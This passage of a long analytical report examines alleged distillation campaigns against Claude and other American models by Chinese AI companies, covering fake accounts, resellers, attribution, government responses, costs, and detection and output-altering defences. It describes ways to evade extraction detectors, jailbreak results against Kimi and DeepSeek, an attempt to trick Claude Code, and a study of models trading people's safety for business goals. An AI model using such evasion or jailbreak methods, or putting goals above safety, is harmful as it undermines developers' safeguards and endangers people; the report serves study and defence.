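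The relaying also affects how people judge Kimi. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, an article on the Taiwanese site Yam News, points out that a user who praises an answer from Claude may give the credit to Kimi. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what share of requests it relays, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on Claude. The 300,000 requests are little more than 1% of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, but Anthropic presents them as one instance of relaying and may not have counted others.

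### Resold conversations

Proxy resellers charge customers for access to a model, and they can also save and sell the conversations that pass through their servers. Anthropic says SenseTime bought users' conversations with Claude from data vendors and included them in its training material. The users had reached Claude through outside applications or routing services, which logged the conversations without the users' knowledge.

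A company that only buys transcripts does not need to query the model, so its purchases leave no trace in Anthropic's records, and closing its accounts would not stop it. Anthropic does not explain how it learned what SenseTime had bought. But SenseTime used Claude to write the software that handled the material, so it may have revealed the source in its prompts.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own or any other Chinese model. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations for training. MiniMax may well have kept the conversations, but the evidence Anthropic gives for this purpose is weak. Customers of a transfer station want American models, and a company might hide its ownership simply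 because the business violates the developers' terms.

### How well the attributions hold up

Anthropic can see that thousands of accounts sent it similar requests, but it has to infer who was behind them. In February it based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, details of the servers involved and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

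This evidence varies in strength. Data that identifies several employees of one company would be hard to explain innocently, unless someone had planted it. A match with a published product plan is much weaker evidence, since anyone can read the plan and competitors often work on the same skills at the same time. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't tell how much each attribution depends on each kind of evidence. It has good reasons to withhold the records, since they contain customers' data and copiers could learn from them which traces to remove.

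Shared resellers are a likely source of error. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In such a pool, an internet address or payment card identifies the reseller rather than the customer, so Anthropic has to sort the requests by other means. It may therefore have named the right companies but attributed the wrong number of requests to some of them. Shared resellers could also explain the similarities among the three campaigns disclosed in February, which CNAS took as a sign of possible coordination.

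Outsiders can check some of the background, because the resellers' shops and software are public. CNAS scanned the internet for the resellers' servers and found them concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, who appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. These remarks make the accusations more plausible in general, but they do not show what any particular company did.

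A model's answer to the question of who made it is poor evidence that its developer, Chinese or American, copied another company's model. When a Chinese model identifies itself as Claude, people often conclude that its developer trained it on Claude's answers. But IT之家 reports that soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, users on several platforms found that it identified itself as Qwen or DeepSeek. A model can learn the names of other companies' chatbots from the large amount of text they have written on the internet. A platform may also have supplied a different model from the one it advertised.

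Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because the companies it accuses are its competitors and it supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that the copying strengthened the case for those restrictions, because Chinese companies' progress depended partly on American models. But the disclosures are embarrassing for a company that advertises security as one of its strengths, since they show that one competitor got more than 151 million answers out of its systems. OpenAI and Google have similar commercial interests, but each saw the activity in its own records, so it is unlikely that Anthropic imagined the whole problem. The evidence that large campaigns took place is stronger than the evidence for any one company's total.

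Some critics accept much of the evidence but object to the way Anthropic presents it. 虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese business site, argues that Anthropic has grouped three different accusations under the name "distillation attack". Training on a model's answers may breach a contract, opening fake accounts is fraud, and forwarding customers' requests abroad is a data protection issue. The writer thinks Anthropic combined them to persuade Congress to outlaw the training itself. The writer also criticizes the founders of China's AI companies, calling them politically foolish for taking such risks.

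The distinction between fraud and training on a model's answers is useful whatever Anthropic's motives were. Evidence of 5,380 fake accounts supports the accusation of fraud, but proving that Moonshot trained a model on the answers requires knowledge of what happened inside the company.

### The American government's advisory

In early September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation named six companies in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). Five of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, also appear in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic's report does not list the sixth, StepFun, but does list Xiaomi and SenseTime.

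The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work. They also describe companies saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. They add that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

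The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains a serious dating error. They write that DeepSeek copied from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

| American model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
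| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash (previews) | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not exact product names, so it is unclear which models they refer to. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, so they can't have contributed to it.

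DeepSeek published updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. An R1 update in May could have used answers from Claude 3.7, for example. But the updates do not explain the whole list. The agencies describe R1 as the model released in early 2025, and GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all appeared after the period ends in mid-2025, so either the period or the list is wrong. Perhaps the agencies combined evidence about several versions of DeepSeek's models and lost track of which version each piece of evidence concerned.

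The list also lacks o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which was available in preview from September 2024 and would have been the obvious teacher for R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not write out long reasoning before they answer. The advisory therefore provides little support for the popular belief that R1 got its reasoning ability from an American model, though DeepSeek may still have used American models for other parts of its training.

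The part about Moonshot has smaller problems. The agencies include GPT-oss-20b among the models it copied, but anyone can download that model from OpenAI, so using its answers would not require fake accounts or a reseller. The agencies also write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says that only one of the copying cases in its September report involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and this appears to be Zhipu's abandoned attempt. Anthropic published only a selection of cases, so the agencies may know of one it left out.

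The advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies know about them, which intelligence agencies often can't do. But Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may partly repeat what the companies told the government. It should not count as fully independent confirmation.

### Replies from the accused and from China

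Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly on the September accusations by 22 September, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. Their silence is not an admission, since companies in a dispute between governments have many reasons to let officials speak for them.

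China's commerce ministry answered the American advisory on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

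Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses it to improve its own models, according to 林. The dispute is over copying without permission and the fake accounts, and the ministry's argument that distillation is common doesn't address either issue. IT之家 quoted Elon Musk as saying that Anthropic itself stole training data on a massive scale and paid billions of dollars in settlements. If true, this makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it has no bearing on either issue or on whether Alibaba sent the requests.

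China's foreign ministry has replied in more general terms. When a White House official accused Moonshot in July of copying an Anthropic model, spokesman Lin Jian objected to politicizing technology and trade (北京青年报, *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应*, 2026). Asked about the advisory in September, his colleague Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to its own efforts (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). After Anthropic's report came out, the ministry said it firmly opposed distorting facts to smear China (Now財經台, *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*).

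China's internet regulator seems to have taken the report's examples of relayed secrets more seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the regulator is investigating both companies over sensitive user data that may have reached Anthropic. Stan adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. The regulator is not focusing on Alibaba, whose campaign was by far the largest. Its concern is Chinese data leaving the country, and Anthropic's examples of relayed secrets came from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

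Unlike Anthropic or the American agencies, the regulator can demand DeepSeek's and Moonshot's internal records, which should show whether they sent customers' requests to Claude. A finding that they did would confirm part of a story that Chinese officials have dismissed as a smear, so the regulator may prefer not to publish it.

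## What copying costs the developer

Anthropic could go on selling Claude after Alibaba had collected the model's answers, but a developer can still lose money when its model is copied. Fraudulent accounts use computing capacity that the developer could have sold. A rival that has used the answers to improve its own model can take customers by charging less. The rival may also catch up sooner, which leaves the developer less time to recover its research spending. The copy may lack the original's safeguards against misuse, although most of the resulting harm would fall on people other than the developer.

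Only the computing capacity is easy to put a price on. The other losses depend on how much the copying improved the rival's model.

### The price of the answers

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had taken from Claude in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each of some 16 million exchanges, he arrived at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, that much text would cost $2.25 million to $6 million.

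Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models Alibaba targeted, cost $25 per million output tokens when Anthropic released it. The table also applies both prices and Lambert's assumption about length to Alibaba's much larger campaign.

| Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $15 per million | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 150–400 billion | $2.25–6 million | $3.75–10 million |
| 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $23–57 million | $38–94 million |

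The higher figures are probably overestimates, because they price every token as output. A program that writes software usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new request, so most of the tokens are input tokens, which cost $5 per million for Opus 4.6. If nine-tenths of a 25,000-token exchange were input, it would cost 17.5 cents instead of 62.5 cents, and Alibaba's total would fall from $94 million to about $26 million. The copier also gets much less distinct training material than the token count suggests, because much of the input is repeated.

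Anthropic's loss also differs from the list price. A copier who pays with a genuine card brings in revenue, while one who uses a stolen card costs the developer whatever it spends on running the model, which should be less than the list price. The loss is greater when the machines are full, because the developer has to slow service for paying customers or turn them away. If the copier uses Larkfield's stolen key, Larkfield gets the bill. Anthropic has not published how many of the 151 million exchanges fall into each of these cases.

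These sums are small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. CNAS estimates that a single training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027. The final run is only part of the expense. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and research costs are the main reason they are not yet profitable.

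The comparison understates the cost of copying, because besides the answers, the buyer needs a capable base model, people who can turn the answers into useful training data, and machines for its own reinforcement learning. Lambert regards the purchase partly as a way around a shortage of chips, since the American developer's machines generate the data. He thinks getting into forbidden accounts is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

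### Measured gains from distillation

The best-known public measurements come from the small models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1. Epoch AI compared several of them with R1. In its table, AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
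|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary model would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. These estimates differ so much that quoting either one alone could mislead. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, but guesses that across a broad range of skills, distillation reduces the compute a company needs several-fold. That is probably not enough to make up for the tenfold advantage of the richest developers.

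Epoch AI also writes in a footnote that these student models learned from R1's full probabilities, which a customer of Claude can't get. But Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes ordinary training on text R1 generated. If Hugging Face is right, the results are more relevant to commercial copying than the footnote implies.

Results with commercial teachers also vary widely between tests. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small student on the reasoning text that GPT, Claude and Gemini models return to customers. It solved 52 to 55% of school word problems, compared with 3% after training on final answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, training on the reasoning text raised its score only from 11% to between 12 and 16%, perhaps because the small student could not follow the longer solutions.

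Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains in programming, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Both findings would be important, but Anthropic has published neither the scores nor the size of the student models. A weak model can gain much more from Claude than a recent version of Qwen or Kimi can, so without those details readers can infer little about what Alibaba or Moonshot gained.

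### Why the gain to a real company is unknown

One way to measure Alibaba's gain is to train the same Qwen model with and without Claude's answers. An outsider would need money and, according to CNAS, the base model, Alibaba's private training data, and the collected answers, which may be spread over the records of several American companies. Outsiders have none of this material in full. Alibaba has its own part of it, but would have to pay for a second training run to make the comparison.

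CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Copying could explain this, because programming skill is easy to collect through an API. A shortage of money could also explain it, since a company that can't work on everything will probably start with the skills customers pay for. Comparing finished models therefore doesn't show whether copying caused the pattern.

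CNAS nevertheless infers that the copying must be worthwhile, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market keep doing it. This inference is weak for the campaigns disclosed in February. The answers would have cost a company a few million dollars at list price, or less with stolen cards, so it might have collected them for a small improvement, or just to see whether they helped. The inference is stronger for Alibaba, which kept moving its campaign to new accounts and collected answers worth tens of millions of dollars.

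Lambert thought in February that the MiniMax and Moonshot collections were large enough to improve a model meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of training examples of this kind. But he did not think the copying was crucial, and in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argued that its importance was declining. Developers now get more of a model's final ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Copied answers mainly help it get started in an unfamiliar field.

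He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Two leading open projects found it very hard to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model worked best. Lambert has a stake in the argument because he distils models himself and objected to the term "distillation attacks" in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. However, other developers can test his finding about teachers.

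Another sceptical argument has held up less well. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) pointed out in July that DeepSeek had one of China's most powerful models although Anthropic had counted few exchanges from it. In September Anthropic attributed millions more exchanges to DeepSeek, all from two weeks in July. These came too late to help train DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the American government had tested in April, so they don't refute Sokhansanj's point about that model. But they show how incomplete a developer's first count can be.

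### The shrinking lead

A developer usually earns most from a model while nobody else has one as good. Suppose it earns $100 million a month more before a rival catches up than after. If copying brings the rival's model forward by one month, the developer loses $100 million, more than the highest estimate for all the answers Alibaba collected. Lost lead time could therefore be the largest cost of copying, but only if copying helps the rival catch up sooner.

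The best closed models have a short lead. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights have trailed them by an average of four months since January 2026. Other measures give longer lags. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so public results may make open models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

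A short lag doesn't prove copying, because rivals have other ways to catch up. DeepSeek has devised and published methods that save computing. Companies can also work out an invention from limited public information. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that within seven months came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, several companies had reasoning models of their own within months. Developers can also distill legitimately, using their own larger models or open ones as teachers. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

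The history of the gap doesn't follow the known campaigns closely either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, uses Epoch AI's combined index to estimate that the Chinese lag shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. The largest campaigns disclosed so far came later, in 2026. They may have kept the gap from growing further, but a chart of scores can't show whether they did. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation.

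In one respect, a very short lag makes simple copying less likely, because a copier has to wait for the teacher's release, collect answers and train on them. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. A copier can shorten the delay by adding the answers late in training, but can't eliminate it.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Moonshot's model and Anthropic's had similar results on three simulated networks used to test hacking ability. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5, which is not open to the general public. Moonshot may have learned useful skills from other Claude models, but it evidently didn't need Mythos 5's answers to match that model's results on these tests.

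Most student models perform worse than their teacher, so a lower score doesn't rule out copying. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the earlier Kimi K3 significantly less capable of cyberattacks than the best models. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A developer whose model is copied can therefore keep a long lead in some skills while losing most of its lead in others.

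The blog Interconnected predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback for some Chinese companies, and that independent companies would suffer more than big technology groups, which have plenty of their own data. That is plausible, though Alibaba, one of those big groups, ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured.

### Customers lost to cheaper models

The White House warned in its April memo that developers could lose sales. ASIS International quotes the memo as saying that foreign companies could sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

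There is little evidence on how copying affects sales. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese models are among the most used on OpenRouter, but that most people who use Claude don't access it there. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) forecasts that open models will win a growing share of API business in repetitive automation, which would include Larkfield's complaints, but it doesn't attribute that growth to copying.

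Suppose Larkfield, which pays $10 a day for its assistant's model, switches to an open model at a quarter of the price. The original developer loses $3,650 a year in revenue. To count this as a loss from copying, the developer would have to show that the open model would not have been good enough without the copied answers. Larkfield handles simple complaints, so an older open model might have done just as well. The developer loses no revenue to copying in countries where it refuses to sell, which for Anthropic include China.

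A low price per token can also mislead buyers. In tests published in September 2025, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Prices have changed since, but customers still have to compare the cost of finished work, including failed attempts and extra tokens.

### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. This must be true of the filters that block dangerous requests, the identity checks and the account bans, because they all run outside the model and training on its answers can't reproduce them. But Claude's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of its behaviour, so a student model might learn it.

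A controlled experiment shows that some attitudes to harm pass to a student model even through answers unrelated to safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept a risk of harm to people when this helped it reach a business goal, and another version to avoid such risks. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller students on the answers that were correct.

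Tang and Yen tested the students on scenarios in which a model managing an operation has to choose between its goal and people's safety. One student avoided the harmful action 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, but only 31% after learning from the other teacher. For a second student, the figures were 52% and 28%. The difference shrank but remained when they left out the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers would have chosen different words. The effect was weaker with a pair of Mistral teachers, and one student hardly showed it.

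The students' refusals of openly harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers'. This is weak evidence that refusals fail to transfer, because the two teachers refused at almost the same rate. On one standard test, the cautious Qwen teacher complied with 5.0% of harmful requests and the other with 5.5%. A better test would compare students of a teacher that refuses often with students of one that rarely does.

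Tests of downloadable Chinese models have found weak protection against determined misuse. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the newer Kimi model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once testers had bypassed its safeguards. AISI reports that the Kimi model did not refuse its hacking tasks, perhaps because an exercise on a simulated network looks more legitimate than a plain request for help with an attack.

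Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can erode a model's safety training. The results for DeepSeek and Kimi fit this view but don't establish it, because nobody has tested the same models without the copied answers. Their developers may have put little effort into making them resist misuse, and Kimi's low rate on direct requests suggests that it learned to refuse from some source. AISI also points out that anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. So even if a student model inherited all of Claude's caution, a user could train it away.

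The harm from missing safeguards therefore depends on how much copying improves the model's abilities. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study this and check whether existing open models already offer the same dangerous help. If Kimi would have become equally good at hacking two months later without Claude's answers, copying gave attackers two extra months with a model that nobody can withdraw.

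## Defences against copying and how well they work

A developer can keep intruders out of its servers, but it has to give its paying customers answers, and those answers are enough to copy a model. Restricting access to logits doesn't stop someone from training a student model on the text alone. The developer can check who opens an account, monitor requests for signs of copying, make the answers less useful for training, and test a rival's finished model for signs that it was copied from the developer's.

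### Identity checks and linked accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most to set up accounts. Proxy resellers can buy false identities and stolen cards, so such checks mainly make each account more expensive. The checks are not much use unless the developer also detects and bans fraudulent accounts quickly. If a reseller pays $5 to open an account and sends 10,000 requests before the developer bans it, the account adds 0.05 cents to the cost of each request. If stricter checks raise the price to $50, it adds half a cent. If the developer also bans the account after 100 requests, it adds 50 cents, which is more than most answers are worth.

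The developer can catch many accounts at once by linking them. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in identical patterns, shared payment methods and took turns, as if a program were spreading the work evenly among them. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Linking accounts can also implicate innocent users. Thousands of students may share one university's internet address, and a reseller's payment card can connect ordinary programmers to a copier.

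In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and volumes that only a large company would normally need. Each sign has innocent explanations. If Larkfield moves its assistant to another developer, its new account will be at full volume the same day. Watching for these signs would also miss an operation like Moonshot's relay, which sent fewer than six requests a day through each account.

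### Why one suspicious request proves little

The developer can also examine the content of requests. In an example from Anthropic, copiers repeatedly asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and to base its conclusions on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". Plenty of honest customers write prompts like that. This one became suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, came from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

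Even a very accurate detector has trouble judging single requests, because copying is rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is part of an extraction campaign, and a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. Among a million requests, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 9% of the flagged requests would be part of a campaign.

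| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction requests | 100 | 99 |
| Honest requests | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Of roughly 1,100 flagged requests, 99 come from copiers, so about 9% of flags are correct. If the developer blocked every flagged request, ten of every eleven blocked requests would come from honest customers.

Counting flags by account helps a great deal. If false alarms occur at random, an honest account with 100 requests will have 0.1 flags on average, and the chance that it has five or more is below one in ten million. An account used only for copying will have about 99 flags from the same number of requests. The developer can therefore ignore single flags and act on accounts with many.

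False alarms aren't entirely random, however. A teacher who has the model write out step-by-step solutions to 100 algebra problems may trigger the detector every time, since her requests resemble those of someone collecting the model's reasoning. Pooling removes random errors, but it makes the developer more confident in errors the detector repeats. A copier can also spread his requests across so many accounts that none gets five flags, and the developer then has to pool the evidence across linked accounts.

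### Comparing batches of requests

PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an early detector that analysed a customer's requests as a group. It was built for classifiers such as image-recognition models. For each new request, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier request from the same customer that received the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many copying programs of the time generated new requests by making small, regular changes to old ones, which distorted the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances deviate too far from a bell curve.

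A newer detector compares whole batches of text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, first turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measure how much a batch of incoming requests, Y, differs from a batch of past honest requests, X, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

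MMD²(X, Y) = 1/(m(m−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here m and n are the numbers of requests in the two batches, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity between two requests in X, and the second is the same average for Y. The third is twice the average similarity between a request in X and one in Y.

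Suppose the requests in an honest batch have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. A copier's requests are all about one subject, so their average similarity is 0.60 to one another and 0.25 to the honest requests. The formula gives the copier's batch a score of 0.30 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.40. A second honest batch, with an average similarity of 0.31 within the batch and 0.30 to the first, scores 0.30 + 0.31 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.01. The copier's batch can therefore score high even if each request in it looks normal.

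The developer sets the alarm level without any examples of copying, by comparing pairs of honest batches 1,000 times and choosing the level that 95% of the MMD² scores stay below. The developer then scores each incoming batch by averaging its MMD² against 20 different honest batches. The measured false alarm rate was much lower than the 5% this rule suggests, probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the level.

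Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 combinations of honest and copying queries, in batches of 1,500. They also adapted older detectors to the same test, including PRADA, SEAT and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of ordinary traffic. The table shows how often each method flagged a batch, by the share of copying queries in it.

| Method | None (false alarms) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
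|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance caught more of the batches with 5% copying, but it also flagged one in seven batches with no copying. PRADA did poorly partly because it was designed for one customer's queries to a classifier, not for mixed batches of text.

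In a batch of 1,500 requests, a 5% share means 75 copying requests. If only one request in 10,000 is for copying, a batch drawn from a developer's whole traffic will usually contain none for MMD to detect. The developer therefore has to group requests by account, or by linked accounts, before comparing them. At six requests a day, a single account in Moonshot's relay would have needed 250 days to fill a batch of 1,500, whereas all 5,380 accounts together filled one in a little over an hour.

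Honest traffic was also easier to recognise in this test than it would be in practice. The honest queries in each test batch came from the same source as the reference queries, so film reviews, for example, were compared with other film reviews. A developer with a general-purpose model has many kinds of customers. Larkfield's requests are all about furniture, so they are very similar to one another and unlike the average request, and by the formula above Larkfield looks like a copier. The developer could instead compare Larkfield's new requests with its earlier ones, but an account used for copying from the start would then also look normal.

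The October benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which two of the same researchers worked on, shows the opposite weakness. Its MMD and SEAT detectors recognised the template-based queries of QEDKS but could hardly distinguish the queries of SeqKD, or plain imitation, from ordinary traffic. This is unsurprising, because most of the SeqKD queries were questions that real users had asked chatbots. Such detectors respond to an unusual mix of questions, which a copier with a supply of natural ones doesn't produce. Moonshot's relayed requests were genuine customers' questions, so MMD might well have failed to flag them even in one large batch.

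### Answers that are bad for training

If the developer can't tell who is copying its model, it can try to send everyone answers that are still useful but make poor training data. Antidistillation sampling does this while the model generates an answer. At most points in a sentence, several next tokens would be acceptable. The developer uses a small model as a stand-in for the student (the model the copier is training) and calculates which of those tokens would do the most damage if the stand-in were trained on them. It then makes the teacher (its own model) choose those tokens more often. DOGe (defensive output generation) instead retrains the teacher's last layer so that its answers stay useful but mislead a student trained on them. Trace rewriting doesn't change the teacher, but rewrites its reasoning before the customer gets it and keeps the final answer.

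All three defences rely on people using a model's answers differently from a student model trained on them. A person who asks what six chairs cost at $17 each needs the correct total, $102, and can ignore a clumsy explanation, but a student model trained on that explanation learns to be clumsy. Honest customers are more likely to notice stronger alterations, especially if they need the explanation.

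Liu and colleagues tested the three defences by training students on altered and unaltered answers to the same queries. Antidistillation sampling made the QEDKS student worse but had little effect on students trained by plain imitation or by SODA. DOGe's results were similarly mixed. Trace rewriting harmed students more consistently, but only modestly. The team attributes these differences to how each copying method uses the answers, so an alteration that spoils one kind of training may be harmless in another. SODA, for instance, uses an answer only as the better one in a pair, where the other is the student's own.

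Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. With these Qwen models, plain imitation transferred little of the teacher's behaviour even without a defence, so a defence had little to prevent. QEDKS transferred much more. The small effect on plain imitation is therefore weak evidence that antidistillation sampling would fail against a large campaign that would otherwise succeed.

The benchmark also allowed only 1,000 queries and ended when the student had finished imitating the teacher. A real company would usually continue with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that appear to work straight after distillation fail after this further training. The altered answers may make a student's solutions worse at first, but if it has learned roughly how to approach a problem,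 it can improve with practice. The answers its developer collects can therefore be much more flawed than a test straight after imitation would suggest.

Jiang's *DistillGuard*, published in March 2026, is an earlier attempt to test such defences systematically. Liu and colleagues list it among benchmarks that cover only part of the field, such as a single family of defences. Developers have to choose between kinds of defence as well as between versions of the same kind, and they can't learn from a test of defences that alter a model's answers whether the money would be better spent on finding fraudulent accounts.

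### Hiding the reasoning

Withholding the reasoning trace, or returning only a summary, is a more common defence than altering the trace to make it less useful to copiers. But the model still has access to its reasoning while it works, so a copier can try to make it repeat that reasoning in visible output.

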